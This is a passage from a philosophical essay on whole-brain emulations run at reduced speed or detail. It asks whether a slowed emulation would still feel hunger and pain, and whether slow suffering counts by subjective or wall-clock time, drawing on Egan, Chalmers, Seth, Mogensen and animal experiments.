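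An emulation's own testimony therefore cannot show whether speed matters to consciousness. In *Permutation City* (Egan 1994), a novel about emulated people called Copies, a character has his Copy's mental states computed out of order to see whether the Copy notices. Egan agrees in *The Dust Theory*, a later set of answers to readers, that these experiments prove nothing, because the Copy's starting state already determines what it will think at the end. Similarly, an emulation that says it felt fine while running slowly would have said so at any speed.

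### An em slowed in mid-sentence

Suppose Joan, an em, is sitting in a virtual kitchen that runs on the same computer as her brain and has no connection to the outside world. She starts to say "I think I left my glasses in the car", which takes her three seconds. After 1.2 seconds her money runs low, and the operator slows both Joan and the kitchen by a factor of 1,000.

| Step | In the kitchen | Wall-clock time at full speed | Wall-clock time with the cut |
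|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | Joan is in the middle of "left" | 1.2 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| 12,001 | A tenth of a millisecond later | 1.2001 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
| 30,000 | She finishes the sentence | 3 seconds | 30 minutes |
| 60,000 | The kettle clicks off | 6 seconds | 80 minutes |

Joan's voice sounds normal to her because the simulated sound and her simulated ears have slowed together. The kitchen clock advances three seconds while she talks. An operator listening live would hear the first few words and then nothing, since a voice that normally vibrates 200 times a second would now vibrate once every five seconds. If he recorded the rest and played it back a thousand times faster, he would hear an ordinary sentence with no break.

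The online game EVE Online slows its clock in much the same way when too many players crowd into one battle. At the slowest setting, according to EVE University, one second in the game takes ten seconds of real time. In *Introducing Time Dilation (TiDi)*, the developer CCP Veritas (2011) proposed the system and expected players to see explosions in slow motion. Players can see this because their brains, unlike Joan's, don't run on the computer being slowed.

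Starvation differs from slowing because it changes the terms of the equation. If x describes only the brain, starvation changes the hormones that reach it, and also changes f, because brain cells that lack fuel respond differently to the same signals. If x covers the whole body, food is one of the inputs, and going without it leads to states with more ghrelin and less leptin. A hungry person can notice hunger because her brain is doing something a well-fed brain would not.

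### Slowing an emulation that is already in pain

If Joan has a headache that will last an hour, slowing her to 1/1000 speed will not make it hurt less. The headache will last nearly 42 days by the operator's calendar, but she will still live through one hour of it. To relieve her, the operator would have to change her state or the rules that update it, perhaps by giving her a simulated painkiller. Pausing her would only postpone the rest of the headache.

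Slowing can spare Joan some pain if help comes from outside the emulation. If a programmer needs a day to find the fault behind her headache, she experiences 86 seconds of pain at 1/1000 speed and a full day of it at normal speed. But if the cure is a simulated pill that takes half an hour to work, she experiences the same half-hour wait at any speed.

According to BioEdge, Sandberg recommends that people assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. The article discusses animal experiments, but the recommendation applies equally to a slowed person, so running someone in pain at 1/1000 speed would be no substitute for treating her pain.

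Hunger carried over from before the scan would persist too. Egan's Copy wakes up ravenous because the original man fasted before his scan. The Copy runs 17 times slower than a biological brain, but this doesn't weaken his hunger. He deals with it by eating virtual muesli and toast, which never run out in his kitchen.

### What an emulation would need in order to feel hungry

The Copy can feel hungry because his builders modelled his body as well as his brain. The software simulates his body in fine detail and takes shortcuts mainly with chewing and saliva, where it uses rough nutrient levels. These feed into models of the cells lining his gut, and from there into his bloodstream. To feel hungry, a real emulation would similarly need a substitute for the hormones that signal how much energy the body has, and neurons that respond to it.

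Current brain models mostly leave out neuromodulation, the chemical adjustment of how neurons behave, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. They rank models by how much of this chemistry each includes, from none, to a single modulator such as dopamine, to several interacting systems. Researchers know of hundreds of these signals in the animals the paper covers, but have sensors for only a small fraction. Electron microscopes also reveal little about which receptors a neuron has, so a scan could trace all the wiring of someone's hypothalamus without showing which cells respond to ghrelin.

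Schons argues in Asimov Press that any viable emulation must include modulatory systems such as hormones, along with an accurate wiring diagram, realistic neural activity and the ability to rewire itself. He says no existing model has all of these.

The emulation would also have to reproduce slow chemistry. The AgRP neurons that drive hunger release GABA, which quickly inhibits other neurons, and neuropeptide Y (NPY), which acts more slowly. *Competition between stochastic neuropeptide signals calibrates the rate of satiation* reports that GABA's effect closely follows the activity of the AgRP neurons. But after researchers stimulated these neurons' fibres repeatedly over 98 seconds, a chemical change in the receiving cells outlasted the stimulation by many minutes. The researchers think NPY may have built up faster than the tissue could clear it.

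This delay seems to matter a lot for eating. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* describes mice whose AgRP neurons could not release one of their three messengers. The researchers stimulated the neurons before offering food, to imitate their activity in a hungry animal. Mice without NPY no longer ate in response, while mice without GABA or the peptide AgRP still did. Restoring NPY in just these neurons restored the response. Because AgRP neurons become less active when food appears, an emulated person with only the fast signals might feel hungry until food appeared and then lose interest in eating.

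Other hunger signals are slower still. Chen and colleagues note that the peptide AgRP takes at least two hours to affect feeding and can increase it for as long as two weeks. The Lifeboat Foundation talk *Reexamining the neurobiological correlates of subjective experience for whole-brain emulation (slides)* argues more broadly that emulations may need processes lasting from milliseconds to years to feel as humans do. If that is right, a model that matched a brain's electrical activity for a few seconds could still lack most of what makes a person hungry.

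Builders might decide to leave hunger out. The simplest way would be to include the whole hunger system and hold its hormones at the levels of someone who has just eaten. The em would still be able to feel hungry, but its hormones would never trigger hunger. Removing the hunger neurons would be riskier, because the same cells affect how rewarding food is, and perhaps other motives.

### Hunger tied to an account balance

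A programmer could write a few lines of code that made an em hungry by raising its simulated ghrelin as its bank balance fell. An employer might want this to make workers thrifty, or an em might choose it as a warning. If the rest of the system worked as it does in a person, this would probably feel like ordinary hunger. The laser experiments similarly made mice eat when they were already well fed.

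Hunger triggered by a low budget might be harder to satisfy than ordinary hunger. Virtual food would cost almost nothing, but an overdrawn em would still be hungry after eating it unless the programmer let a full stomach lower the hunger signal. Yet anyone with access to the code could end the hunger by changing a number, without giving the em any more money or computing.

The relief might not be immediate, since the effects of NPY last for tens of minutes in mice. If the hunger took 20 subjective minutes to fade, an em running at 1/1000 speed would stay hungry for nearly two weeks of outside time.

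### Parts that keep outside time

Careless engineering could make a slow em hungry. Suppose the operator slows Joan's brain to 1/1000 of normal speed, but a different server keeps simulating her body at normal speed. The five hours between lunch and dinner would pass in 18 seconds of her time. A 20-minute meal would take two weeks of her body's time, so her body would get only a few mouthfuls a day. It would starve even though she had plenty of food in front of her, and if its hormones reached her brain, she would feel it.

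The solution is to slow the body as well, which would also take less computation. EVE Online's developers had to decide which of the game's timers to slow. CCP Veritas proposed that the recharging of a ship's shields should slow down with the battle, while certain long timers should keep to ordinary time so that players couldn't change when those timers ran out. Joan's digestion should slow with her brain, just as the shields' recharging would slow with the battle.

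Live pictures and sound from outside would cause a different problem, because they would seem sped up to Joan. If she watched a garden through a camera, the sun would cross the sky in about 43 seconds. A ten-minute phone call would last 0.6 seconds for her, at a pitch too high to hear. Egan's Copy is slowed much less, but outside speech is still a brief squeak that software has to replay four octaves lower. Relatives can slow themselves down to visit a Copy, but an afternoon together takes half a week of outside time, so most exchange video recordings.

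A raw sensory feed might make an emulation running at 1/1000 speed dizzy or frightened, much as a sensory disorder might. It would not make her hungry, and switching it off would end the symptoms. A recording slowed to match her speed would look and sound normal, but she could not converse with the person in it.

A robot body would be harder to manage. Hanson expects faster ems to suit proportionally smaller bodies, so an em at a thousand times human speed would have a body about a millimetre tall. An em at 1/1000 of human speed would be too slow for a human-sized robot. If it normally reacts to a stumble in a fifth of a second, it would now take more than three minutes, and the robot would fall long before then. To the em, this would feel like a severe loss of coordination. A poor em would be better off giving up the robot and living in a virtual room.

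### Cutting detail instead of speed

An operator could also save money by running an em at full speed but computing its brain less precisely. This changes f, so the argument that an em wouldn't notice being slowed doesn't apply.

Researchers have already had to choose between speed and precision with much smaller models. SpiNNaker, a computer built from many small processors to simulate networks of neurons, can run in real time if it updates the neurons once every millisecond. It discards incoming signals when a processor stays busy for too long. *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker and the Neural Network Simulation Software NEST* (van Albada, Rowley and colleagues, 2018) reports using it to simulate about 77,000 neurons, the number beneath one square millimetre of cortex. Some currents in the model fade with a time constant of half a millisecond, so the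 simulation needed steps of a tenth of a millisecond. With those steps, SpiNNaker was about as accurate as NEST, a standard simulation program running on a conventional computing cluster, but it ran around 20 times slower than real time.

Rhodes, Peres and colleagues (2019), in *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware*, report that no signals were lost in that slowed run. They also explain that a machine sized for the average load would have to slow down or lose information when activity peaks. In one short stretch, the model produced an average of 17 excitatory and 8.3 inhibitory spikes per step, but the peaks reached 55 and 38. The team then reorganised how the processors shared the work and ran the same model in real time for 12 hours.

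Nobody thinks this small circuit feels anything, but an em on a machine too weak for its brain would face the same choice, and would probably lose the most signals when its brain was busiest. Depending on which signals were lost, the result might be like a concussion, a fever or early dementia. This would be closer to illness than to hunger, though the Minnesota volunteers also complained of mental fog.

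Some cuts might do no harm. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that if a model's errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, its behaviour is practically indistinguishable from what the original might have done. Researchers now make much larger cuts. Asimov Press reports that one simulation of 86 billion neurons gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth as many as in a real brain. An em that lost most of its synapses would presumably lose much of its memory and character too.

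Deleting old memories would save a poor emulation little money, because storage is so much cheaper than running. If its memories were deleted anyway, the emulation might not feel anything, just as someone who has completely forgotten a holiday does not miss it until a friend mentions it.

Cutting detail from the scenery does the least harm. In Egan's novel, the software computes a room finely only where the Copy is looking, and reduces a painting behind his back to a grey rectangle. He can't detect this, although knowing about it bothers him for a while. The savings depend on how much of the computing goes into the scenery. CCP Veritas considered updating EVE Online's physics less often, but the physics accounted for only 5 to 10 percent of the server's load. Slowing the clock saved far more and didn't change the game's rules. An em's brain would probably need far more computing than its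 scenery, so slowing would usually save more for an em as well.

### Interruptions and rollback

A poor em might run on spare hardware and stop whenever a better-paying customer needed the machine. If the operator saves its state before each stop and later resumes from that state, the computation continues from where it left off. EVE Online's *Time Dilation* describes a routine that pauses the entire game universe while the servers shut down. An em in a self-contained room could go through 50 such pauses a day without noticing. If it had a live view of the outside world, it would see that view jump after each pause.

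Rollback is worse. If the hardware fails before the operator saves the latest state, the em restarts from an older archive and loses whatever it has lived through since that archive was made. Joan might be four minutes into a story about her sister's wedding when the machine fails, and then begin again, believing she is telling it for the first time. A friend listening from outside would already have heard those four minutes, and if this kept happening he would think she had severe amnesia.

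Joan could still have suffered during the lost minutes. If she had a toothache and the machine failed ten times in a row, each time four minutes after restarting from the same archive, she would have been in pain for 40 minutes and would remember none of it.

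## Whether a mind run very slowly is conscious

Joan would describe her toothache in the same words at any clock speed, so we can't learn from her testimony whether the pain fades as she slows down. We need some other reason to think that the same sequence of states brings the same experience at any speed before we can conclude that a slowed emulation still suffers.

### Fading and dancing qualia

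The philosopher David Chalmers gives the best-known argument of this kind in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the throb of a headache. Chalmers holds that two systems have the same qualia if they have the same functional organization at a fine enough level of detail. By functional organization he means the system's parts, the states each part can be in, and how those states depend on earlier states and on inputs.

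Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing someone's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same job. If the all-silicon version feels nothing, then experience either vanishes when the surgeons replace one particular neuron, which would require a strangely abrupt law of nature, or fades along the way. Chalmers imagines a person halfway through the process, Joe, at a basketball game. Joe praises the bright red uniforms but sees a pale pink. He has all the thoughts of someone with a throbbing headache but feels only a twinge. He is rational and attentive, yet wrong about almost everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the chips must preserve experience.

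Perhaps the chips would change experience without removing it, so that the silicon person sees blue where the original saw red. Then two people somewhere in the series must have noticeably different experiences, though no more than a tenth of their brains differs. Chalmers imagines installing the second person's silicon circuit in the first person's head as a backup, with a switch. Each flip changes the colour the man experiences when he looks at an apple. The rest of his brain receives the same signals either way, so he never notices his qualia "dance". Chalmers accepts that this is logically possible, but thinks it even less believable than Joe's case.

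A proposal called Access Monitor Prevent uses this argument to find out which digital minds are suffering. Developers would build an advanced system only if an ordinary human could in principle be turned into it through a series of small replacements that preserve how everything functions. If dancing qualia don't happen, the resulting system must feel roughly as that human would. The developers could then monitor it for the states that accompany suffering in humans and prevent them. Brain emulations are among the few systems likely to qualify.

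The proposal doesn't require functionalism to be true of everything. An antimatter copy of you might work exactly as you do, but no series of replacements could turn you into it, because its parts would annihilate yours on contact. We therefore couldn't use the argument to infer what the copy felt.

### Applying the argument to speed

Chalmers mentions speed as a small loophole in his argument. A circuit from a much slower system can't take over part of a normal brain, because its signals would arrive late. The slow system could be sped up before the switch, but the change of speed might itself alter its experience. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary if speed could alter experience when nothing else could, but he doesn't pursue the question further.

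An emulation allows a more direct version of the argument, which Chalmers does not give, because an operator can change the clock speed of the whole brain. Suppose Joan's toothache throbs at full speed and she feels nothing at 1/1024 of that speed, ten halvings away. Either the pain stops at one particular halving, so that she is in agony at 1/64 and comfortable at 1/128, or it fades, and at some speed in between she feels a faint ache while telling her sister that it is the worst pain of her life. If the operator switched between full speed and 1/1024 while she talked, her pain would come and go, but she would describe it as constant.

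Unlike the original, this version doesn't require a silicon neuron that fits into a living brain, since the same chips run the emulation at every speed. But it is weaker in another way, because slowing affects every part of Joan at once. When Chalmers flips his switch, at least nine-tenths of the brain stays as it was, and we might expect that much of a person to notice an apple changing colour. A critic could say that below some speed there is no Joan left to be mistaken, and Chalmers himself finds error less absurd when "there is nobody in there to be wrong". The critic would still have to accept either that consciousness stops at an exact speed or that Joan is badly wrong about her pain at the speeds in between.

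### Whether Joan would have to notice

Both versions assume that an attentive, rational person would notice a large change in her own experience. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, disagrees. He does not find it absurd that she could introspect and miss a real difference if exactly the same information reaches the front of her brain. A commenter on his post replies that Chalmers never claimed to have found a contradiction.

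In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth reports that the philosopher Ned Block thinks the replacement argument assumes its conclusion. If consciousness depends on what a brain is made of, it will change as the neurons are replaced. Seth adds that the person need not notice, since experience can change without the person experiencing the change. People do miss large changes in what they are looking at, but usually because their attention is elsewhere, whereas Joan can think only about her tooth.

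A comment in the forum discussion *How to resist the fading qualia argument* offers an argument that doesn't need introspection to be as reliable. A brain and an exact simulation of it would form the same beliefs about their experiences, because the same functional structure produces those beliefs. It would be a surprising coincidence if only the brain's beliefs were true. The argument also applies to speed. The same chain of states leads Joan to believe she is in pain whether she runs at full speed or at 1/1000 of it. If she is right only at full speed, whatever makes her pain real has no influence on her belief that she has it. This doesn't prove that the slow Joan is in pain, but anyone who denies that she is has to explain why her belief deserves less trust.

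### Seth's argument about time

All this assumes that Joan is conscious at full speed. Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, doubts that any ordinary digital computer could be. One of his reasons is that an algorithm specifies only the order of its steps, so the computation stays the same whether the next step comes after a microsecond or a million years. A living brain's activity is tied to physical time, because its cells must work continuously to hold off decay. Conscious experience also seems to flow rather than move in jerks from one state to the next.

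An algorithm is the same however much time passes between its steps. Seth takes this as a reason to doubt that computation produces pain. A functionalist can accept the same fact but hold that computation does produce pain. On that view, a toothache would hurt like any other even if a million years passed between the steps of the computation.

Seth's argument applies equally to slow and fast emulations. Joan's computer moves from one discrete state to another at any speed, and none of its parts has to keep itself alive. If Seth is right, she probably feels nothing at either speed. He also connects emotion and mood to the brain's predictions about the condition of the living body it has to regulate to survive. A computer program has no living body to regulate.

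Seth thinks Chalmers's experiment fails at the start because some neurons apparently fire to clear waste from their own metabolism, so a perfect silicon replacement would need a metabolism too. Chalmers had considered this kind of objection. He replied that if silicon cannot do what neurons do, then no silicon system has the brain's organization, and his principle doesn't apply to it. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, likewise notes that the principle is consistent with a world in which only neurons and similar cells can have the organization that consciousness needs. The principle therefore survives the objection, but it remains open whether Joan has that organization.

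Her builders could model the waste as one more number in her state. Seth would answer that modelling a process is not the same as carrying it out, just as nothing gets wet inside a weather simulation. A commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* points out that a simulated calculator really does add. So we would need to know whether simulated pain is real pain, as simulated addition is real addition, and this is very close to the question we started with.

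Seth admits that he has no decisive argument for tying consciousness to life, and that his view is a minority one. *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness* objects that people who hold such views often don't make clear which property computers lack or why it matters. Continuous time is at least a specific candidate, but Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, replies that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. Analogue chips, for example, use continuously varying quantities. An em on such chips might meet Seth's requirement of continuous time, and it would then matter whether slowing the chips changed anything.

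### Theories that depend on physical timing

Some theories of consciousness mention particular speeds. In an early proposal listed in Seth's 2025 article, Francis Crick and Christof Koch linked conscious perception to neurons firing in synchrony at gamma frequencies, around 40 times a second. At 1/1000 speed, one cycle of a 40-hertz rhythm takes 25 seconds. If consciousness requires 40 cycles per second of outside time, slowing Joan would make her unconscious.

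But perhaps the neurons only need to fire together relative to how quickly they respond to each other. Joan's neurons would still do this, because their responses would have slowed by the same factor. In a normal brain, the rhythm has both the right frequency and the right timing relative to the neurons' responses, so we cannot learn which of these matters by measuring normal brains.

Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory measures how much the physical parts of a system constrain one another's past and future states, beyond what they would do separately. The result depends on how finely one divides the system in space and time. According to the theory, experience exists only at the scale where the measure is highest. Its supporters usually put the timescale for a human brain at tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

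The theory applies to the machine that runs Joan rather than to the brain it models. Its supporters argue that ordinary processors are poorly integrated whatever program they run, so Joan would have almost no experience on one at any speed. She might be conscious on hardware whose physical parts affected one another as neurons do. If every part then ran a thousand times slower, the theory's measure of integration should peak at a timescale a thousand times longer, because the theory does not fix the timescale in advance. The result might differ if the parts worked at normal speed but spent most of their time waiting.

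Chalmers's argument counts against this theory. Supporters of the theory have to accept that an operator could switch Joan's pain off and on without her noticing, by moving her between ordinary and brain-like hardware while keeping her sequence of states the same.

### Slow systems and intuition

Block and John Searle both described systems that seem unlikely to have minds, even if they are organized like brains. Block imagined the population of China doing the work of neurons, and thought it bizarre that this would produce a group mind. Searle imagined using water pipes or wind machines instead. These systems would be very slow, although slowness was not the main objection for either of them. If a person needs a second to do what a neuron does in a millisecond, Block's nation would run at about 1/1000 of human speed, the same as Joan.

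Chalmers replies that it is just as counterintuitive that a hundred billion neurons produce consciousness, but they do. He also extends the replacement argument to these cases by imagining that tiny people replace a brain's neurons one by one. The people then take over each other's jobs, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one person does everything. The result resembles Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules. Chalmers thinks the whole system would have experiences, though the person doing the work would not share them.

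Such a system would be far slower than any em Hanson considers worth running. If the clerk spent one second on each of 86 billion neurons, a single step would take about 2,700 years. At 10,000 steps per subjective second, one second of toothache would take about 27 million years. Unlike Joan's case, which changes only the speed, this example also changes the material and the number of workers. Many people will find it incredible that anyone could be in pain in such a system, but it is hard to tell which of these changes they are reacting to.

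In "Fast Thinking", a reply to Searle, Daniel Dennett argues that speed matters to intelligence because an intelligent creature has to respond to events in time. An antelope that takes an hour to recognise a lion recognises it too late to escape. An em at 1/1000 speed has the same problem if it controls a robot or has to answer a creditor by noon. Joan, however, can still catch a falling cup in a virtual kitchen that has slowed with her. Dennett's argument would explain why a slow em seems stupid from outside, but it gives us no reason to think that Joan's tooth has stopped hurting.

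### Evidence from cooling

Cooling is the closest anyone has come to slowing a whole human brain evenly and asking the person how it felt. Many biological processes run two or three times slower for every 10 °C drop in temperature. Michael Long and Michale Fee cooled HVC, a brain region that zebra finches depend on for song. This stretched the song by up to 45 percent, from single notes to whole phrases, but barely changed the sounds themselves.

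Crabs tolerate larger changes. Eve Marder's laboratory found that a small group of neurons driving the movements of a crab's stomach had a rhythm about four times slower at 7 °C than at 23 °C, but each neuron still fired at roughly the same point in the cycle. A thousandfold slowdown is about equal to five successive fourfold slowdowns. These experiments show that some neural circuits can keep their pattern while running more slowly. They don't show whether the animals' experience changed, or whether the crabs had any experience at all.

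Human brains cope much less well with cold. People usually lose consciousness by the time their core temperature falls to about 28 °C, when many processes in the brain have slowed by only a factor of two or three. But cooling slows some ion channels and synapses more than others, so signals that used to arrive together no longer do. Losing consciousness in the cold therefore doesn't show that a brain slowed evenly would be unconscious.

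The blog post *And everyone gets a robot pony* (2012) raises this problem against the idea of speeding up an emulated mind. Axons differ in length and synapses differ in how they respond, so the post asks how anyone could change the speed without disrupting the interactions between them. This is a good objection to speeding up or slowing down living tissue, but an emulation's software counts every delay in steps, so all the delays stretch by the same factor when the emulation is slowed. We can therefore infer little about Joan from a chilled patient's confusion.

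Cooling cannot slow a living brain to anywhere near 1/1000 speed. If processes slow threefold for every 10 °C, a thousandfold slowdown requires about 63 °C of cooling, which would take a human brain from 37 °C to −26 °C, and it would freeze long before that. Surgeons sometimes cool patients below 20 °C and briefly stop their circulation. The brain's electrical activity stops too, and patients can wake with their memories and character intact. This supports the idea that a mind can survive a pause, but it is not evidence about how a very slow mind would feel.

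### What each view implies for an em in pain

Suppose Joan has a toothache and her builders have modelled everything in the brain that contributes to pain.

| View | Does she hurt at full speed? | Does she hurt at 1/1000 speed? |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers's principle, extended to speed | Yes | Yes, in the same way |
| Seth's view that consciousness depends on life | Probably not | Probably not |
| Integrated information theory, ordinary computer | Hardly at all | Hardly at all |
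| Integrated information theory, brain-like hardware | Possibly | Possibly, if every part slows equally |
| Consciousness needs a rhythm fixed in outside seconds | Possibly | No |
| Searle's and Block's doubts | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Dennett on speed and intelligence | Not addressed | Not addressed |

On most of these views, a slowed em is conscious if and only if the same em is conscious at full speed. Slowing would remove consciousness only if consciousness needed a rhythm fixed in outside seconds, and anyone who believes this has to explain why the operator's clock matters more than Joan's. An employer who thinks full-speed ems can suffer therefore has little reason to think slow ones can't.

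Slowing Joan down might still help protect her. Access Monitor Prevent recommends watching for signs of suffering, and an operator who did so would have more time to pause her before a pain got worse.

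## Whether slow suffering is less suffering

When Joan runs at 1/1000 speed, a toothache that feels the same to her lasts a thousand times longer by everyone else's clock. We have to decide whether its badness depends on that duration or on the one she experiences. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2014 that whenever the length of an experience matters morally in itself, its subjective length is what counts.

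In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom apply this principle to fast minds. They expect digital minds to think at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware. They argue that if such a mind lives thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, we should measure the benefit of a longer life in subjective years. A digital mind could therefore buy more life by paying for more speed. By the same principle, Joan, running at 1/1000 speed, can gain or suffer only a thousandth as much in a calendar year.

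### One headache on two clocks

Let E be the intensity of a pain at a given moment of outside time, t, and let s be the clock speed. The two ways of adding up its badness are

by subjective time: ∫ E(t) · s(t) dt

by wall-clock time: ∫ E(t) dt

The total amount of a steady pain can be measured as intensity times lived hours or as intensity times outside hours. With one hour of an ordinary headache as the unit, we can compare Joan, who runs at 1/1000 speed, with a twin who runs at full speed in two cases. In the first, the headache wears off after one lived hour. In the second, it continues until a technician arrives after ten outside days.

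| | Full-speed twin | Joan at 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Wears off after one lived hour:** time outside | 1 hour | about 42 days |
| Badness by subjective time | 1 | 1 |
| Badness by wall-clock time | 1 | 1,000 |
| **Ends when help comes in ten days:** time lived | 240 hours | about 14 minutes |
| Badness by subjective time | 240 | 0.24 |
| Badness by wall-clock time | 240 | 240 |

If the technician could treat one of them today and the other in ten days, measuring suffering by subjective time would give her a strong reason to treat the twin first, while measuring it by wall-clock time would give her no reason to prefer either.

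Measuring pain and pleasure by wall-clock time has the odd consequence that running an em faster would reduce its pain and running it slower would increase its pleasure. At a thousand times human speed, Joan's hour-long headache would be over in 3.6 seconds and so would hardly matter, although she would remember an hour of it. An em at a millionth of human speed would take 19 years to enjoy a ten-minute cup of coffee, and all 19 years would count as pleasure, even though they would use no more computing than ten minutes at human speed.

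Biological brains raise the same problem. Lee (2013), in *Subjective Duration*, imagines a choice between two sessions of equally intense pain, each an hour long. Before one of them, someone doubles the speed of all the processing in your brain, so that the hour will be like two ordinary hours. Lee thinks common sense favours the session at normal speed, but he also thinks it is very hard to say what the sped-up session contains more of.

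### Felt duration and the speed of thought

In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (*Noûs*, 2025), Mogensen argues that nobody has explained subjective duration in a way that makes it matter for welfare. He first separates felt duration from judged duration. Someone who has been in pain for six minutes but believes it was five is no better off for the mistake. So if subjective duration matters, it must be part of how the pain feels.

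Psychologists have mostly studied how people judge duration. Some have also asked people how fast time seemed to pass. For sounds of up to half a minute, the answers were unrelated to people's estimates of how long the sounds lasted. But such questions only detect time that feels unusually fast or slow, and an em that has always run at 1/1000 speed would presumably say that time feels normal. Mogensen therefore looks for whatever changes in a person when time seems to slow down, and asks whether its normal level could differ between kinds of mind.

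The first candidate is the speed of thought. People in mortal danger often report that time slowed down. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour felt that the car took five minutes to stop, though it took a few seconds. The philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips explain such reports by saying that we perceive the length of outside events relative to our own mental activity, so the same event seems to last longer when our thoughts speed up.

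Mogensen finds this plausible as an account of how time feels, but he doesn't think that feeling makes a pain worse. If two people have equally intense headaches for ten minutes, he sees no reason why it should matter in itself that one has more thoughts in that time. He accepts that racing thoughts can make a pain hurt more, by making someone dwell on it or expect the worst, but then the extra harm comes from greater intensity.

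He also thinks the account is hard to apply to very different minds, because nobody has a unit for amounts of thought. Asking whether a human has thought more than a hummingbird might be like asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. This is less of a problem for Joan, because we can compare her thoughts with her twin's one by one.

On this account, slowing Joan in her closed kitchen does not change how time feels to her, because the kettle slows down with her thoughts. If she watches the garden through a camera instead, time seems to pass quickly, but her tooth hurts just as much. Her case supports Mogensen's view that this kind of felt duration is not what makes a long pain bad.

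### Counting frames of experience

The second candidate is the number of moments that make up an experience. Consciousness may come in separate frames, like a film, even though it seems continuous. Karl Ernst von Baer suggested in the nineteenth century that the rate of these frames sets our sense of time, so that an event feels longer when it takes up more frames. Carla Merino-Rajme has recently defended a similar theory.

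Some evidence suggests that people perceive in frames. Under steady light, a spinning disc can appear to turn backwards, as wheels do in films. In another experiment, people watched a stream of vertical lines, some of them shifted slightly sideways. Two opposite shifts cancelled each other out if they came within 450 milliseconds of each other. But when shifts came at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancelled, though the last two were much closer together. This suggests that the brain combines visual information in separate batches. Some who have reviewed such evidence find it unconvincing.

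Mogensen asks why, even if experience has frames, a pain should be worse for having more of them. One possible answer is that frames are the units of pain. But a mind with continuous experience seems possible, and we couldn't count its frames. If we treated each unbroken stretch of consciousness as one frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse for such a mind than one second.

He considers two better explanations. The first is that a mind with more frames per second notices peaks that a mind with fewer blurs together. Some philosophers think badness rises faster than intensity, so that a pain twice as intense is more than twice as bad. Suppose badness is the square of intensity. A pain that alternates evenly between 2 and 8 then has an average badness of (4 + 64) ÷ 2 = 34. If a mind felt only the average intensity, 5, its pain would have a badness of 25. But this gives no reason to think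 a perfectly steady ache is worse with more frames.

The second explanation assumes that we are briefly unconscious between frames. If each frame lasts x milliseconds and each gap y milliseconds, a higher frame rate could fill the gaps with pain. It could make the pain worse by a factor of at most

1 + y/x

because once the gaps have gone there is nothing left to fill. With frames of 10 milliseconds and gaps of 90, the limit is ten. For a mind running a million times faster than ours to suffer a million times as much per hour, we would have to be unconscious for all but a millionth of our waking lives. Mogensen adds that this explanation really measures pain by the clock, since more frames are worse only because they fill more outside time.

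On the gap theory, with the same figures, an hour's headache at full speed contains 36,000 frames and six minutes of actual pain. At 1/1000 speed, the 36,000 frames are spread over 42 days. If each frame still lasts 10 milliseconds, the total is still six minutes, and slowing Joan hasn't made her headache any worse by either clock. If each frame stretches to ten seconds, the total is 100 hours. How bad a slowed pain is by the wall clock would therefore depend on whether its moments get longer or only further apart.

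### Flickering lights and fast animals

Much of the interest in felt duration comes from people who want to compare animals' suffering. They often use critical flicker-fusion frequency, the rate at which a blinking light starts to look steady. Mogensen gives it as about 60 flashes a second for humans, 146 for a small bird called the pied flycatcher, and 200 to 350 for honeybees, dragonflies and flies. Animals with higher flicker-fusion frequencies also react faster. An assassin fly can see something and prepare to act within 6 to 9 milliseconds, while human photoreceptors need 30 to 60 milliseconds just to start signalling the brain.

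If felt time rose in proportion to flicker-fusion frequency, a flycatcher would experience about 2.4 hours for each human hour, and a honeybee between three and six. In 2020 Jason Schukraft, of the research group Rethink Priorities, estimated that songbirds and honeybees experience time at 2 to 10 times the human rate. He gave about a 70 percent chance that animals differ in their rate of experience in ways that matter morally.

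Flicker fusion may be a poor guide to felt time, even in people. Lee points out that hearing separates events in time much more finely than sight does, yet what we hear doesn't seem to pass more slowly than what we see. Closing your eyes cuts off a lot of information but doesn't make time speed up. In one experiment, people in free fall overestimated how long they had been falling but could not read a rapidly alternating display any better than usual, so time can seem to stretch in memory without any improvement in eyesight. A bee's eyes might be fast because it has to steer between flowers, in which case their speed tells us little about how quickly it processes a burn.

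An emulation avoids this problem because we know its clock speed exactly. At 1/1000 speed, a light outside that blinked once every 17 seconds would look steady to Joan, but we wouldn't need to test her eyesight to know how slow she was. The parts of her brain that process pain and light have slowed by the same factor. So doubts about flicker fusion, though good reasons to be cautious about bees, don't make Joan's case less certain.

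### One life at several speeds

Many people think subjective duration is what counts because of cases like Joan's. In a more detailed case that Mogensen discusses, tiny probes record all of Simone's neural activity from birth to death. Engineers then simulate her life several times at different speeds, with one run taking less than an hour and another taking decades. Each simulated Simone has the same experiences. It seems natural to say that their pleasures and pains make their lives equally good or bad, and that subjective duration must therefore be what counts.

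Vacchablogga's *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) states the underlying assumption that two experiences have the same intrinsic value if they feel exactly the same. None of the Simones could tell from the inside which run she was in, so under this assumption their pains would be equally bad.

Mogensen replies that this depends on which moments we compare. If we compare the Simones one outside hour after each run begins, one may be dead while another is still a baby. If we compare them at the same point in their lived time, we have already assumed that lived time is what matters. We could try to avoid choosing by saying that two experiences are indistinguishable if there is some way to pair their moments so that nobody could tell the two moments in any pair apart.

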